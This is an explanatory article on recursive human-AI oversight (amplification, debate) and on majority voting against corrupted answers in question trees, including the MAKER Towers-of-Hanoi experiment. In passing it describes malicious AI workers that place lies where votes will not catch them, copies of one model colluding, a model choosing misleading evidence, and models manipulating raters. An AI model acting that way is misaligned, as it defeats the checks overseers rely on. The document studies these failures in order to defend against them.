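# Redundancy and majority voting against corrupted answers in recursive human-AI oversight

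## How a hard question is split among many answerers

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for checking an AI system's work when it is too long or too difficult for one person to judge. An overseer breaks a hard question into smaller questions, breaks those into smaller ones still, and gives each piece to a person or an AI model that can manage it. The answers pass back up and combine into an answer to the original question, so one wrong answer near the bottom can make the final answer wrong. Engineers who build reliable machines from unreliable parts usually deal with errors by doing the same work several times and taking a majority vote. How well this works for people and language models depends mostly on why their answers go wrong.

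Developers train an AI model with a signal of how well it has done, and such methods are needed for tasks where that signal is hard to get. In Go, a program can compute the signal by counting the score, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives designing a transit system and securing a large computer network as tasks where neither works, because no person can do the whole job or judge whether someone else has done it well. Developers could instead use a stand-in that is easy to measure, such as user satisfaction, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, warned that a model which learns to maximise such a stand-in may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

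Splitting a task that is too hard for one person can work if that person can identify its parts and do very small pieces of it. OpenAI uses the example of defending a computer network. A person who could never defend the whole network can still see that the job includes considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

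### The question tree

Suppose an AI model has written a 300-page report concluding that a new malaria drug is safe in pregnancy, and a health ministry has to decide whether to believe it. No official has the months needed to check every page. If the ministry asks the model whether the report is sound, the model will be judging its own work.

So the ministry splits the question "Does the evidence in this report support its conclusion?" into ten questions, one for each chapter. The fourth question is whether the chapter on liver damage shows that the drug does not harm the liver. That chapter makes ten main claims, and each gets its own question, such as whether liver trouble was as rare among the treated women as among the rest. Each claim rests on ten small facts that anyone can check in a few minutes, such as whether the table on page 112 lists 14 cases among the treated women, or whether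 14 out of 700 is 2%.

The result is a question tree. Each node is a question together with the work of answering it, and the top node is the root. A worker is the person or AI model that answers one node. The fan-out, b, is the number of subquestions a node splits into, here ten. A sub-answer is the answer to a subquestion, and it passes up to the node directly above. A corrupted answer is one that is wrong, whether by accident, by a bias that many workers share, or by intent.

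Workers at the bottom only look things up, while those higher up have to choose the subquestions and draw a conclusion from the sub-answers, and they can fail at either. An official who never asks what happened to the women who left the trial early may get a hundred correct sub-answers and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which describes a method for training models to work in such trees, treats choosing subtasks as a separate skill, because rewarding a model for solved subtasks does not measure whether they were the right ones to create.

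Trees of this kind now exist in practice. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes language-model agents that hand sub-tasks to fresh copies of themselves, which may do the same in turn. The agent decides when to delegate, what to ask for and how to combine the results, so the tree takes shape as the work goes on.

### Iterated amplification

Amplification means building a more capable answerer by letting one answerer consult many copies of itself or of an AI model. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a training method that involves a person, H, and a model, X, which starts out untrained.

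1. H takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question in the light of what came back.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part in this, which is to say the subquestions and the final answers, so that the person's time does not limit the process.
3. The imitation of H, together with copies of X, works through many more questions and produces a large stock of questions with answers.
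4. X trains on that stock until it can predict the answers directly, with no subquestions and no help.

Researchers often call the last step distillation, because it compresses the slow work of a whole team into one fast model. The cycle then repeats with the better X in the role of assistant. (In the experiments all four steps ran in parallel.)

At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. In the ministry's case, X would first learn to compare a figure with a table. H could then settle a whole claim by asking X ten such questions, and X would learn to settle claims in a single step, and later whole chapters. X is always learning to imitate a team slightly better than itself, and if all goes well it ends up approximating what the paper calls an "exponentially large team of copies of H". The finished model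 does not keep the tree of questions, and it may reach its answers by a quite different route from H's, so nobody can trace a bad answer back to the node where it began.

That paper's evidence for the method is narrow. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and replaced the human with a hand-written program that always split the question correctly. Questions at the lowest level automatically got a correct answer. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program for each problem, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. The experiments show that the training loop can be stable, but they could not test what happens when H makes mistakes, because the program that replaced H made none.

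Iterated amplification tries to approximate an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that same person would answer it with the same machine at hand. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who consults further copies, and so on without end. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the non-profit Ought, gives a numerical example. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They get 100 assistants, who are fast copies of them with 15 minutes of subjective time each, and every assistant gets 100 assistants of their own. With these two layers of helpers, the tree has 10,101 workers who each think for no more than 15 minutes but together provide more than 2,500 hours of thought.

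It is an open question whether hard thinking can be split into fifteen-minute tasks. Christiano and colleagues need only a weak version of the claim, that a person coordinating several copies of X does somewhat better than one copy alone, even if the arrangement is wasteful. For error, it matters more that every worker in HCH is the same person, with the same blind spots.

### Debate

Running the whole tree takes a lot of work, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to visit only one path through it. Two AI models play a zero-sum game in which they see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

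In the ministry's case, the first model answers that the report is sound. The second answers that it is not, because chapter 4 fails. The first defends chapter 4, the second attacks the chapter's claim about liver trouble, and they narrow the dispute until they disagree only about what the table on page 112 lists. The judge then checks that page. The two models have debated four of more than a thousand questions, and the judge has had to settle only the last of those four.

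This works if it is, in the paper's words, "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give a clear example. One debater states how many prime numbers there are below some huge limit, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater splits that half again, and the opponent points again. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 rounds of halving lead to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on debate, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that both models have the tree in their heads, and that one path down it is enough to verify properties of the whole.

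This saving has a drawback, because the models that choose the path in debate are trying to win, whereas in amplification a separate copy of X answers each subquestion with no stake in the answer at the top. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues hints at the consequences. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, where the liar had found this judge easy to fool. Later work gives debate formal protocols with guarantees about how much error they tolerate.

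### How errors compound

If a node relies on ten decisions, each of which independently goes wrong 1% of the time, and any single failure spoils the result, the chance that all ten come out right is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. The node therefore fails almost 10% of the time.

Larger trees are much more likely to contain an error. The ministry's tree has one root, ten chapter questions, 100 claim questions and 1,000 small checks, which makes 1,111 nodes. The base error rate, ε, is the probability that one worker gets one node wrong when its sub-answers are right. If errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely, the probability that a tree of N nodes has no errors is (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and N = 1,111, this probability is about 1 in 70,000. The table gives the same probability for trees of other depths, all with a fan-out of ten.

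| Levels below the root | Nodes | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 89.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 32.8% | 89.5% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.0014% | 32.9% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 11,111 | practically 0 | 0.0015% | 32.9% |

Making every worker ten times more reliable lets the tree grow only one level deeper. Improving workers alone is therefore a slow way to get deeper trees, which is the argument for redundancy, including the voting scheme known as reliability amplification.

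In iterated amplification, the levels of the tree correspond to rounds of training, so errors compound from one round to the next. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this even though their H made no mistakes. The team's accuracy on problems of a given depth was slightly lower than X's accuracy on problems one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers from X to get one right. Distillation might undo some of the damage, since a model trained on many examples can average out unsystematic errors, but the model will still copy systematic ones.

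This arithmetic assumes that any wrong node ruins the result, which is sometimes close to true. In tests where a language model worked through a problem in several written steps, the research group EleutherAI often saw one mistaken step carry through to the final answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that reasons in one long text runs the same risk. A tree contains some of the damage because it discards a subtask's intermediate reasoning when the subtask ends, so a mistake there can affect the rest only through the returned answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff. Splitting a task into s separate model calls creates s possible points of failure instead of one, but errors are easier to detect and correct in small pieces.

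For the ministry's report, the assumption is too pessimistic about catching flaws. Suppose the rule is to reject the report if any check fails. A single false alarm among the thousand small checks is then enough to reject a sound report, and a 1% error rate produces about ten, so the tree will almost always reject good reports. But if the report contains one real flaw, the tree misses it only if a worker errs at one of the four nodes on the path from the flaw up to the root, and the chance of that is at most about 4%.

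*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) describes a system that deliberately uses this asymmetry. A model checks a long solution by splitting the text in half, then splitting the halves, until the pieces are too simple to divide. It looks for errors in the full text and in every piece, and pools what it finds. An error it misses in the full text can still turn up in a smaller piece. False alarms also accumulate in the pool, so a separate validation step has to deal with them.

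Independence is also a simplification. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of AI agents that work out sales tax in five steps, uses the product of the step accuracies only as a reference point. If the agents misclassify a product at the first step, they are likely to get the tax rate and the exemptions wrong as well. When errors cluster on the same hard cases, the share of fully correct runs is higher than the product of the accuracies, because fewer runs contain an error. Clustering therefore helps a chain of steps, but it severely weakens a majority vote.

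Roush (2013) raises a philosophical objection to this style of calculation in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, observing that if every added step must add error, then checking a proof or consulting an expert must make a conclusion less reliable. The formula (1 − ε)^N holds for steps that the conclusion depends on, but a step that can correct an earlier mistake needs a different formula.

### Three sources of corruption

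A worker may make a careless mistake, such as reading the wrong row on page 112 and reporting 41 cases where the table lists 14. The same person would probably get it right if asked again, and so would a colleague. The arithmetic above describes this kind of error, and repetition works best against it.

A worker may also be malicious. Suppose that one of the AI models checking the report wants the drug approved, sees that a figure does not match its source, and answers that it does. An honest second worker would expose the lie. But a malicious worker can save its lies for the nodes where they matter, so its average error rate is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Other workers may also be its allies. If they are all copies of one model, whatever made one lie may be present in the rest.

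On some questions, the evidence misleads every worker. Suppose the table on page 112 leaves out, without saying so, the women who quit the trial because they fell ill. Its figures match those in the text, so every careful, honest worker who is asked whether liver trouble was rare among the treated women will conclude that it was. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry that human judges tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and they suggest a majority vote of several judges as a possible remedy. Voting helps to the extent that the judges hold different beliefs, but it doesn't correct for the table on page 112, because all of them see the same faulty evidence. The model that wrote the report may even have chosen that table to produce a particular answer at the root, and this will work even if every worker in the tree is honest and competent.

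## Majority voting when errors are independent

If one official misreads the table on page 112 and reports 41 cases of liver trouble, two colleagues who correctly report 14 can outvote the first. The ministry can make any single answer as reliable as it likes by assigning enough workers whose errors are independent. But its tree contains more than a thousand answers, and the amount of work needed to protect them depends on where the votes take place.

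### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that picks one of two answers by majority vote, and it has three premises:

- One of the answers is right, and which one it is does not depend on how the group votes.
- Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, and p is more than one half.
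- The voters' errors are independent.

Under these premises, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones settles close to p. Since p is more than one half, the correct tosses are almost certainly the majority.

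The first premise clearly holds for the question of whether page 112 lists 14 cases. It is less certain for questions higher up the tree. Whether chapter 4 shows that the drug is safe for the liver depends on how much risk counts as safe, and two officials with different standards may disagree without either making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most such cases as badly defined questions. The theorem applies again once someone sets the standard, for example by asking whether the drug causes liver trouble in more than one woman in a hundred.

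The second premise requires equally good voters. If an official who is wrong 1% of the time gets two assistants who are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority of the three is wrong 4.3% of the time, so the ministry would do better to ask the official alone. People may also try less hard when they know that many others are working on the same decision, so seven officials could each be less careful than one working alone.

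Of these premises, language models are most likely to violate the third. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so a large panel of them may be worth only a few independent votes.

### How quickly the error falls

In terms of the base error rate, ε = 1 − p. With three voters, all are wrong with probability ε³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), since any of the three can be the one who is right. Adding these gives the error of a three-way vote:

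f(ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

Voting reduces errors by a larger factor when the workers are more reliable. For ε = 1%, the majority's error rate is 0.0298%, or about 1 in 3,400, which is about 34 times lower than a single worker's. For ε = 10%, the error rate falls only to 2.8%, and for ε = 40%, only to 35.2%.

For larger groups, there is a simple upper limit on the error. A majority of n voters can be wrong only if the share of correct votes, which should be about p, comes out at one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often an average of independent votes can stray that far. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, uses it to show that

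probability that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of voters, at a rate proportional to the square of their edge over a coin toss. Under this formula, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1% takes about 350 voters who are right 60% of the time, 1,400 who are right 55% of the time, or 35,000 who are right 51% of the time. When voters are accurate, the bound is far above the actual error. For seven voters with ε = 1%, the bound is 3.5%, while the exact error is about 1 in 3 million.

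When workers are barely better than chance, checking an answer can take far fewer calls than voting on it. Aksu considers a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing one check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. Passing five in a row raises the probability that it is right from 55% to more than 99.9%. This takes a few dozen calls, including the work of replacing rejected answers. The checkers' errors must also be independent, so five copies of a checker with the same blind spot would not achieve this.

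### Voters who are right less than half the time

If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that when each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 voters, 92.6% with 51 and 97.9% with 101. By symmetry, when each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 24.7% of the time with 11 voters and 2.1% with 101.

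A worker can be good on average and still be right less than half the time on the questions that matter. Suppose 2% of the claims in a report contain a real flaw. A worker who passes 99% of sound claims but notices only 40% of the flaws is right about 98% of the time. If the ministry replaces this worker with a panel of eleven equally good workers, whose errors are independent on every claim, overall accuracy rises to about 98.5%, because the panel almost never raises a false alarm. But the panel catches only a quarter of the flaws, a decline that an official who looked only at overall accuracy would miss.

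The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem with very specific claims. People may rarely accept that the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even when it will, yet be right nearly every time they reject such a claim. Measuring ε separately for each possible right answer would reveal both problems.

### More than two answers

Many questions in a tree have more than two possible answers. The usual rule is then plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. List and Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for this rule. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the chance that the right answer wins approaches 1 as the group grows, even if each voter is right less than half the time.

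In one of their examples, there are five options, and each voter picks the right one 35% of the time. The most popular wrong option gets 20%, and the other three get 15% each. The right option wins 88.3% of the time with 51 voters and 97.4% with 101. In another example, there are three options, and each voter picks the right one 40% of the time and the wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time. These voters are right more often, but with 101 of them the right option wins only 69.2% of the time, because one wrong option is almost as popular.

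So the result of the vote depends on the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer. For the table on page 112, random misreadings do little harm because they scatter over many numbers. It would be much worse if the layout led 40% of readers to the row below, where the figure is 41, and only 35% to the correct row. A plurality vote would then settle on 41, and adding voters would make this more certain.

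Plurality voting also needs correct answers to match. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues note in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) that majority voting can fail when correct answers are diverse. For example, ten correct programs for the same task may all be different, and each would then get one vote.

### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

Like a question tree, a machine has many parts that depend on one another. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when every part fails with some probability ε. He assumed that the failures were independent, though he thought it "a good deal more realistic" for the failures to be related.

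Without correction, the output of a long enough process no longer depends on its input. Von Neumann's example is a loop that stores one bit by circulating it repeatedly, with a chance ε of flipping it on each pass. After enough passes, the bit is as likely to be wrong as right.

His remedy was to build three copies of a machine and send their outputs to a part that reports the majority. But this vote-counter is also a part, so it fails with probability ε as well. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the result is wrong when the vote goes wrong and the counter works, or when the vote goes right and the counter fails. This gives

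η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Even if the three copies are perfect, η′ is ε, so a machine that ends in a single part can't be more reliable than that part.

The formula also sets a threshold for ε of 1/6. When copies are right only slightly more than half the time, a three-way vote multiplies their small lead by about 1.5, and a faulty counter multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. Repeated voting preserves the lead only if the product is more than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6. Above that, each round of voting moves the machine's accuracy closer to 50%. If ε is 8%, repeated voting holds the error at about 10%.

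But a machine that only votes does no useful work. When a part combines three different inputs, an error in any one of them can spoil the output, and the other two can't outvote it. Von Neumann therefore alternated layers of voting with layers of work. Let f_ε(η) be the error after a vote with a fallible counter. The error after the next layer of work is then at most ε + 3f_ε(η). This bound must be no larger than η, or errors can build up from layer to layer, and it can meet that condition only if ε is below 0.73%. With ε = 0.41%, the machine can keep its error at or below 2% no matter how many layers it has.

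This proved that errors can be controlled, but von Neumann called the construction "impractical" because the number of parts roughly triples with every extra layer. In his second design, a bundle of many wires carries each signal, and the machine reads the signal from the state of most of the wires. After each operation, extra parts take majority votes among the wires to reduce errors in the bundle. The wires must be shuffled before each vote because wires from the same part carry the same error. With large enough bundles, the error can be as small as the designer wants, since no single wire carries the final answer.

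When the answers in a question tree are numbers, such as 14 and 41, a few lines of code can count the votes with practically no error. When the answers are paragraphs of text, a person or a model has to decide which of them agree. If that judgment is wrong at 0.01% of nodes and each mistake spoils the result, a tree of 1,111 nodes fails 10.5% of the time, however many workers vote. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) describes a way around this problem for computers, in which each of the three modules in the next layer gets its own vote-counter. A faulty counter then gives a wrong input to only one module, and the next vote can correct the error.

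### Voting at the root or at every node

The simplest way to add redundancy to the ministry's tree is to run the whole tree three times and take a majority vote on the final answers. At ε = 1%, a single run is right about once in 70,000 tries, so the chance that at least two of three runs are right is about 6 in 10 billion. Voting lowers the chance of a right answer here because each run is right far less than half the time.

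Voting across runs hardly helps even if the final answer is a number, where wrong runs would give different answers and two matching right answers could win. The ministry would need about 140,000 runs to expect even two right answers, which means more than 150 million calls to workers.

Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed the same choice for computers. A computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of surviving. Using three such computers and voting on their final output lowers the chance to 31%. But if the designer divides the computer into 60 modules, triplicates each one and puts a perfect vote after each, the chance rises to 95%. With imperfect vote-counters that work 99.9% of the time, the best design has 1,000 modules and a reliability of 98.8%, though 67 modules are enough for 95%. Dividing the computer into more than 1,000 modules makes it less reliable,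 because the extra counters fail more often than the smaller modules do.

In a question tree, the equivalent is to vote at every node. Several workers get the same question and the same sub-answers, and only the majority's answer goes up to the next level. The table shows the effect of voting if ε is 1%, the vote-counters are perfect and a wrong answer at any node makes the final answer wrong. The figures are calculated from the binomial formula, not measured in an experiment.

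| Votes per node | Chance that a node's majority is wrong | Failure of a tree of 1,111 nodes | Calls for 1,111 nodes | Failure of a tree of 1,111,111 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 99.999% | 1,111 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 28% | 3,333 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% | 5,555 | practically certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.04% | 7,777 | 32% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.0014% | 9,999 | 1.3% |
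| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.00005% | 12,221 | 0.05% |

Three votes at every node take 3,333 calls and give the right answer 72% of the time. Three full runs take the same number of calls but almost never give the right answer.

Each two extra votes make a node's error nearly 30 times smaller, while another level of the tree makes the number of nodes only ten times larger. The tree in the last column is a thousand times bigger than the ministry's, and it needs just four more votes per node to be about as safe. In general, a tree of N nodes fails with probability at most N times the error of one node. Combining this with Hoeffding's limit shows that the tree's failure rate stays below a target δ if the number of votes per node is at least

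n = ln(N/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

The number of votes per node therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with the tree's size. Aksu proves a similar result using checkers instead of votes. In that paper's example, a 121-node tree whose workers are right 55% of the time needs seven checks per node to bring the whole tree's failure rate down to 1%.

This limit doesn't require errors at different nodes to be independent, though independence does matter among the workers who vote on the same node. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove the same for a chain of reasoning steps, where the chance of failure is at most the number of steps times the highest error rate of any step, even if one step affects the next. With three votes per node, the ministry's tree would fail at most 33% of the time, compared with 28% if errors at different nodes were independent.

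The number of votes can also vary from node to node. One rule is to collect votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin, which saves calls on easy questions.

Philosophers have studied a small version of the same problem. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compare two ways for a group to answer a question: voting on each part and deriving the conclusion, or voting directly on the conclusion. In an earlier chapter, *Democracy and Argument*, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) found that voting on the parts is clearly better if the aim is to be right for the right reasons, and usually better even if only the conclusion matters.

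One kind of exception arises when workers are poor at judging the parts. Suppose a chapter contains two flaws, either of which is enough to reject it, and each worker independently spots each flaw 45% of the time. A single worker rejects the chapter about 70% of the time. A majority of three such workers rejects it 78% of the time if they vote on the whole chapter, but only 67% of the time if they vote on each flaw separately. Voting on each flaw does worse because each worker is right less than half the time about each flaw, but more than half the time about the chapter.

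### Separate subtrees for each voter

In the scheme above, all the voters at a node rely on the same sub-answers. The alternative is to give each of three voters its own subtree, so that they share no sub-answers, and to do the same within each subtree.

Let e be the probability that a sub-answer is wrong after its own three-way vote. A voter at the node above needs b of these, and is wrong if any of them is wrong or if the voter makes a mistake. The probability of this is at most b·e + ε. Because the three voters have separate subtrees, their errors are independent, and the error after they vote is at most

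e′ = f(b·e + ε), where f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

Nodes at the bottom of the tree have no sub-answers, so their error is f(ε). For the ministry's tree, with b = 10 and ε = 1%, the error is 0.030% at the bottom, 0.050% and 0.067% at the next two levels, and 0.083% at the root. The root error is much lower than the 28% that results from three votes per node with shared sub-answers.

But giving each worker separate sub-answers takes about 25 times as many calls as sharing them. The root needs three workers, each with ten subquestions that need three workers each, and so on down. The total is 3 + 90 + 2,700 + 81,000 = 83,793 calls, compared with 3,333. If the ministry instead shared the sub-answers and used seven votes per node, the failure rate would be 0.04%, about half as high, with 7,777 calls.

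Separate subtrees have one theoretical advantage, which is that three votes per node can be enough at any depth. To see when, let x = b·e + ε be the error of one voter before the vote. If the cubic term in f is small enough to ignore, x stops growing from level to level when

x = 3b·x² + ε

This quadratic equation has a solution only if ε is at most 1/(12b), which is about 0.83% for a fan-out of ten. If ε is 0.5%, the error after each vote stays at about 0.01% however deep the tree goes. With shared sub-answers and three votes, the same workers would give an 8% failure rate in the ministry's tree and almost certain failure in a tree of a million nodes.

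The ministry's ε of 1% is just above the threshold. The formula still gives an error of only 0.44% with ten levels below the root, but the error is 17% with thirteen levels, and with fourteen the formula gives no protection.

Von Neumann's condition has the same form, with a fan-out of three. With perfect vote-counters, his threshold would be about 1/36, or 2.8%. Fallible counters lower it to 0.73%, because each part then depends on three counters as well as on itself. The amount of work also has the same form. With separate subtrees, it grows 30-fold with each level of the ministry's tree, while the number of questions grows only tenfold.

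For independent errors, then, sharing sub-answers and adding votes is the better choice in a tree like the ministry's. But every shared sub-answer is a single point of failure. If the vote on page 112 goes wrong and passes up 41, all seven workers who judge the claim about liver trouble will receive 41. They may all agree on the wrong conclusion, without any sign of the earlier error. With separate subtrees, one voter might receive 41 and the other two 14.

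Voters who share sub-answers also share the subquestions. If the worker who splits a question leaves out a subquestion, every voter at that node gets the same incomplete set of sub-answers. Extra votes then help only if voters can object that a subquestion is missing.

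## Language models voting on every step of a long task

Whether language models make independent errors is an empirical question. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested voting with a system called MAKER, which they described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER made 1,048,575 consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake. It chose each move by a vote among fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

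### A puzzle with a million steps

In the Towers of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked a single model to write out the list of moves, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

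MAKER shows each call only the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. Each call returns its move and the resulting position, and the position that wins the vote goes to the next step. The steps form a question tree with a fan-out of one and shared sub-answers, so a wrong position that won one vote would carry through to every later step.

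Since the strategy fixes the correct move at every step, Meyerson and colleagues could measure error rates on a sample of steps before paying for the full run. The rates differed between models but hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The team used them to estimate what the whole puzzle would cost with each model. Of OpenAI's commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest once the cost of voting was included, although gpt-4.1-nano cost less per word and o3-mini made fewer errors.

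### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other, so the number of voters varies. The experiment used k = 3. If the first three answers match, voting stops, but a 2–1 split requires more calls.

Suppose that all wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

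1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the right answer wins a vote 4–1. That sequence of votes has probability p⁴(1 − p). Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins 4–1, which has probability p(1 − p)⁴, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The ratio is the same for a win by 3–0 or 10–7, because each pair of opposing votes contributes the same factor to both probabilities. With a lead of k votes, the odds that the winner is right are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k, regardless of how many votes were cast.

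For one of the ministry's workers, who is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, that the leading answer is right. Reaching that lead takes 3.06 votes on average. With this rule at every node, the ministry's tree would fail 0.11% of the time and take about 3,400 calls. Fixed panels of three take almost as many calls but fail 28% of the time, because they accept 2–1 results. Fixed panels of seven fail less often but need more than twice as many calls.

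Each extra vote in the required lead, k, multiplies the odds that the correct answer wins by p/(1 − p). With an error rate of 0.1%, that factor is 999, so requiring one more vote is enough for a task nearly a thousand times longer. Like the size of a fixed panel, k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the smallest k for which the formula gives at least a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

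| Disks | Steps | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% | ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 42 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 59 |

Inaccurate workers still need many votes. If they are wrong 40% of the time, reaching a lead of 42 takes 210 votes per step on average.

### Why each call makes only one move

Letting each call make more moves lowers the chance of a correct vote, even though it might seem to save compute. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, so a call that makes m moves gives a correct vote only if all m are right. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of that is p^m. With a 1% error rate per move, it is 37% for 100 moves and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 moves.

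A response with 1,000 moves is a thousand times longer, but the task then needs only a thousandth as many votes, and these two effects cancel. What remains is the waste. For the same k, the task costs about 23,000 times as much as it does with one move per call. In general, for a task of s steps,

cost is proportional to s·k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

which rises exponentially with m. With one move per call, the cost is proportional to s·k, and since k grows with the logarithm of s, a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much.

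### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER discards responses before the vote if they exceed 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or break the required format. In early tests, Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that both were signs of confused reasoning. At step 539,011, for instance, one response treated disk 2 as free to move even though another disk was on top of it. It then listed three legal moves, although the strategy guarantees only one, and rechecked them repeatedly until it ran out of space.

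To measure the filter's effect, the team allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of voting. About 10% of responses longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 shorter ones. But long responses were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, and k would have been 3 either way.

The filter made more difference to repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong only once or twice in a million steps. This happened far more often when the team kept long responses and used a program to repair bad formatting. Discarding the suspicious responses reduced the number of these double errors, but not to the level expected if errors were independent. So the model erred repeatedly at some steps, and its wrong answers there were often unusually long or badly formatted.

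A length limit works in the puzzle because no step needs a long answer. In the ministry's tree, a long response about liver damage might come from the one worker who looked carefully, and the limit would then remove the best vote.

### How independent the errors were

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong in both runs, which they took as a sign that errors were independent enough for voting to work. This is fairly weak evidence, because at an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run contains only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of all errors tended to recur, two such runs would share no errors about 6% of the time. Repeated errors did appear in the full run, which had a hundred times as many steps.

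Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other step. For a vote to last that long, at least eight of the 18 answers must be wrong, which would practically never happen if every answer had the same 0.1% error rate. The paper includes two of the wrong answers. In the puzzle's notation, the last number in a peg's list is the top disk, but in both answers the model read the first number as the top. It therefore mistook disk 14 for the top disk on the third peg, which was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 there.

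MAKER counted these two responses as different answers only because their resulting positions differed; one listed disk 13 first and the other listed it last. This split the misreading's votes between two wrong answers, which helped the right answer win. The filter could not catch either response because neither was too long or badly formatted.

More votes can rescue a step like this only if the right answer is still the most common one. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, make the point precisely for a majority vote among interchangeable voters. As the panel grows, its failure rate falls towards the share of questions on which each voter is wrong more than half the time, and no number of extra votes gets it lower. (A question on which voters are wrong exactly half the time counts as half a question.)

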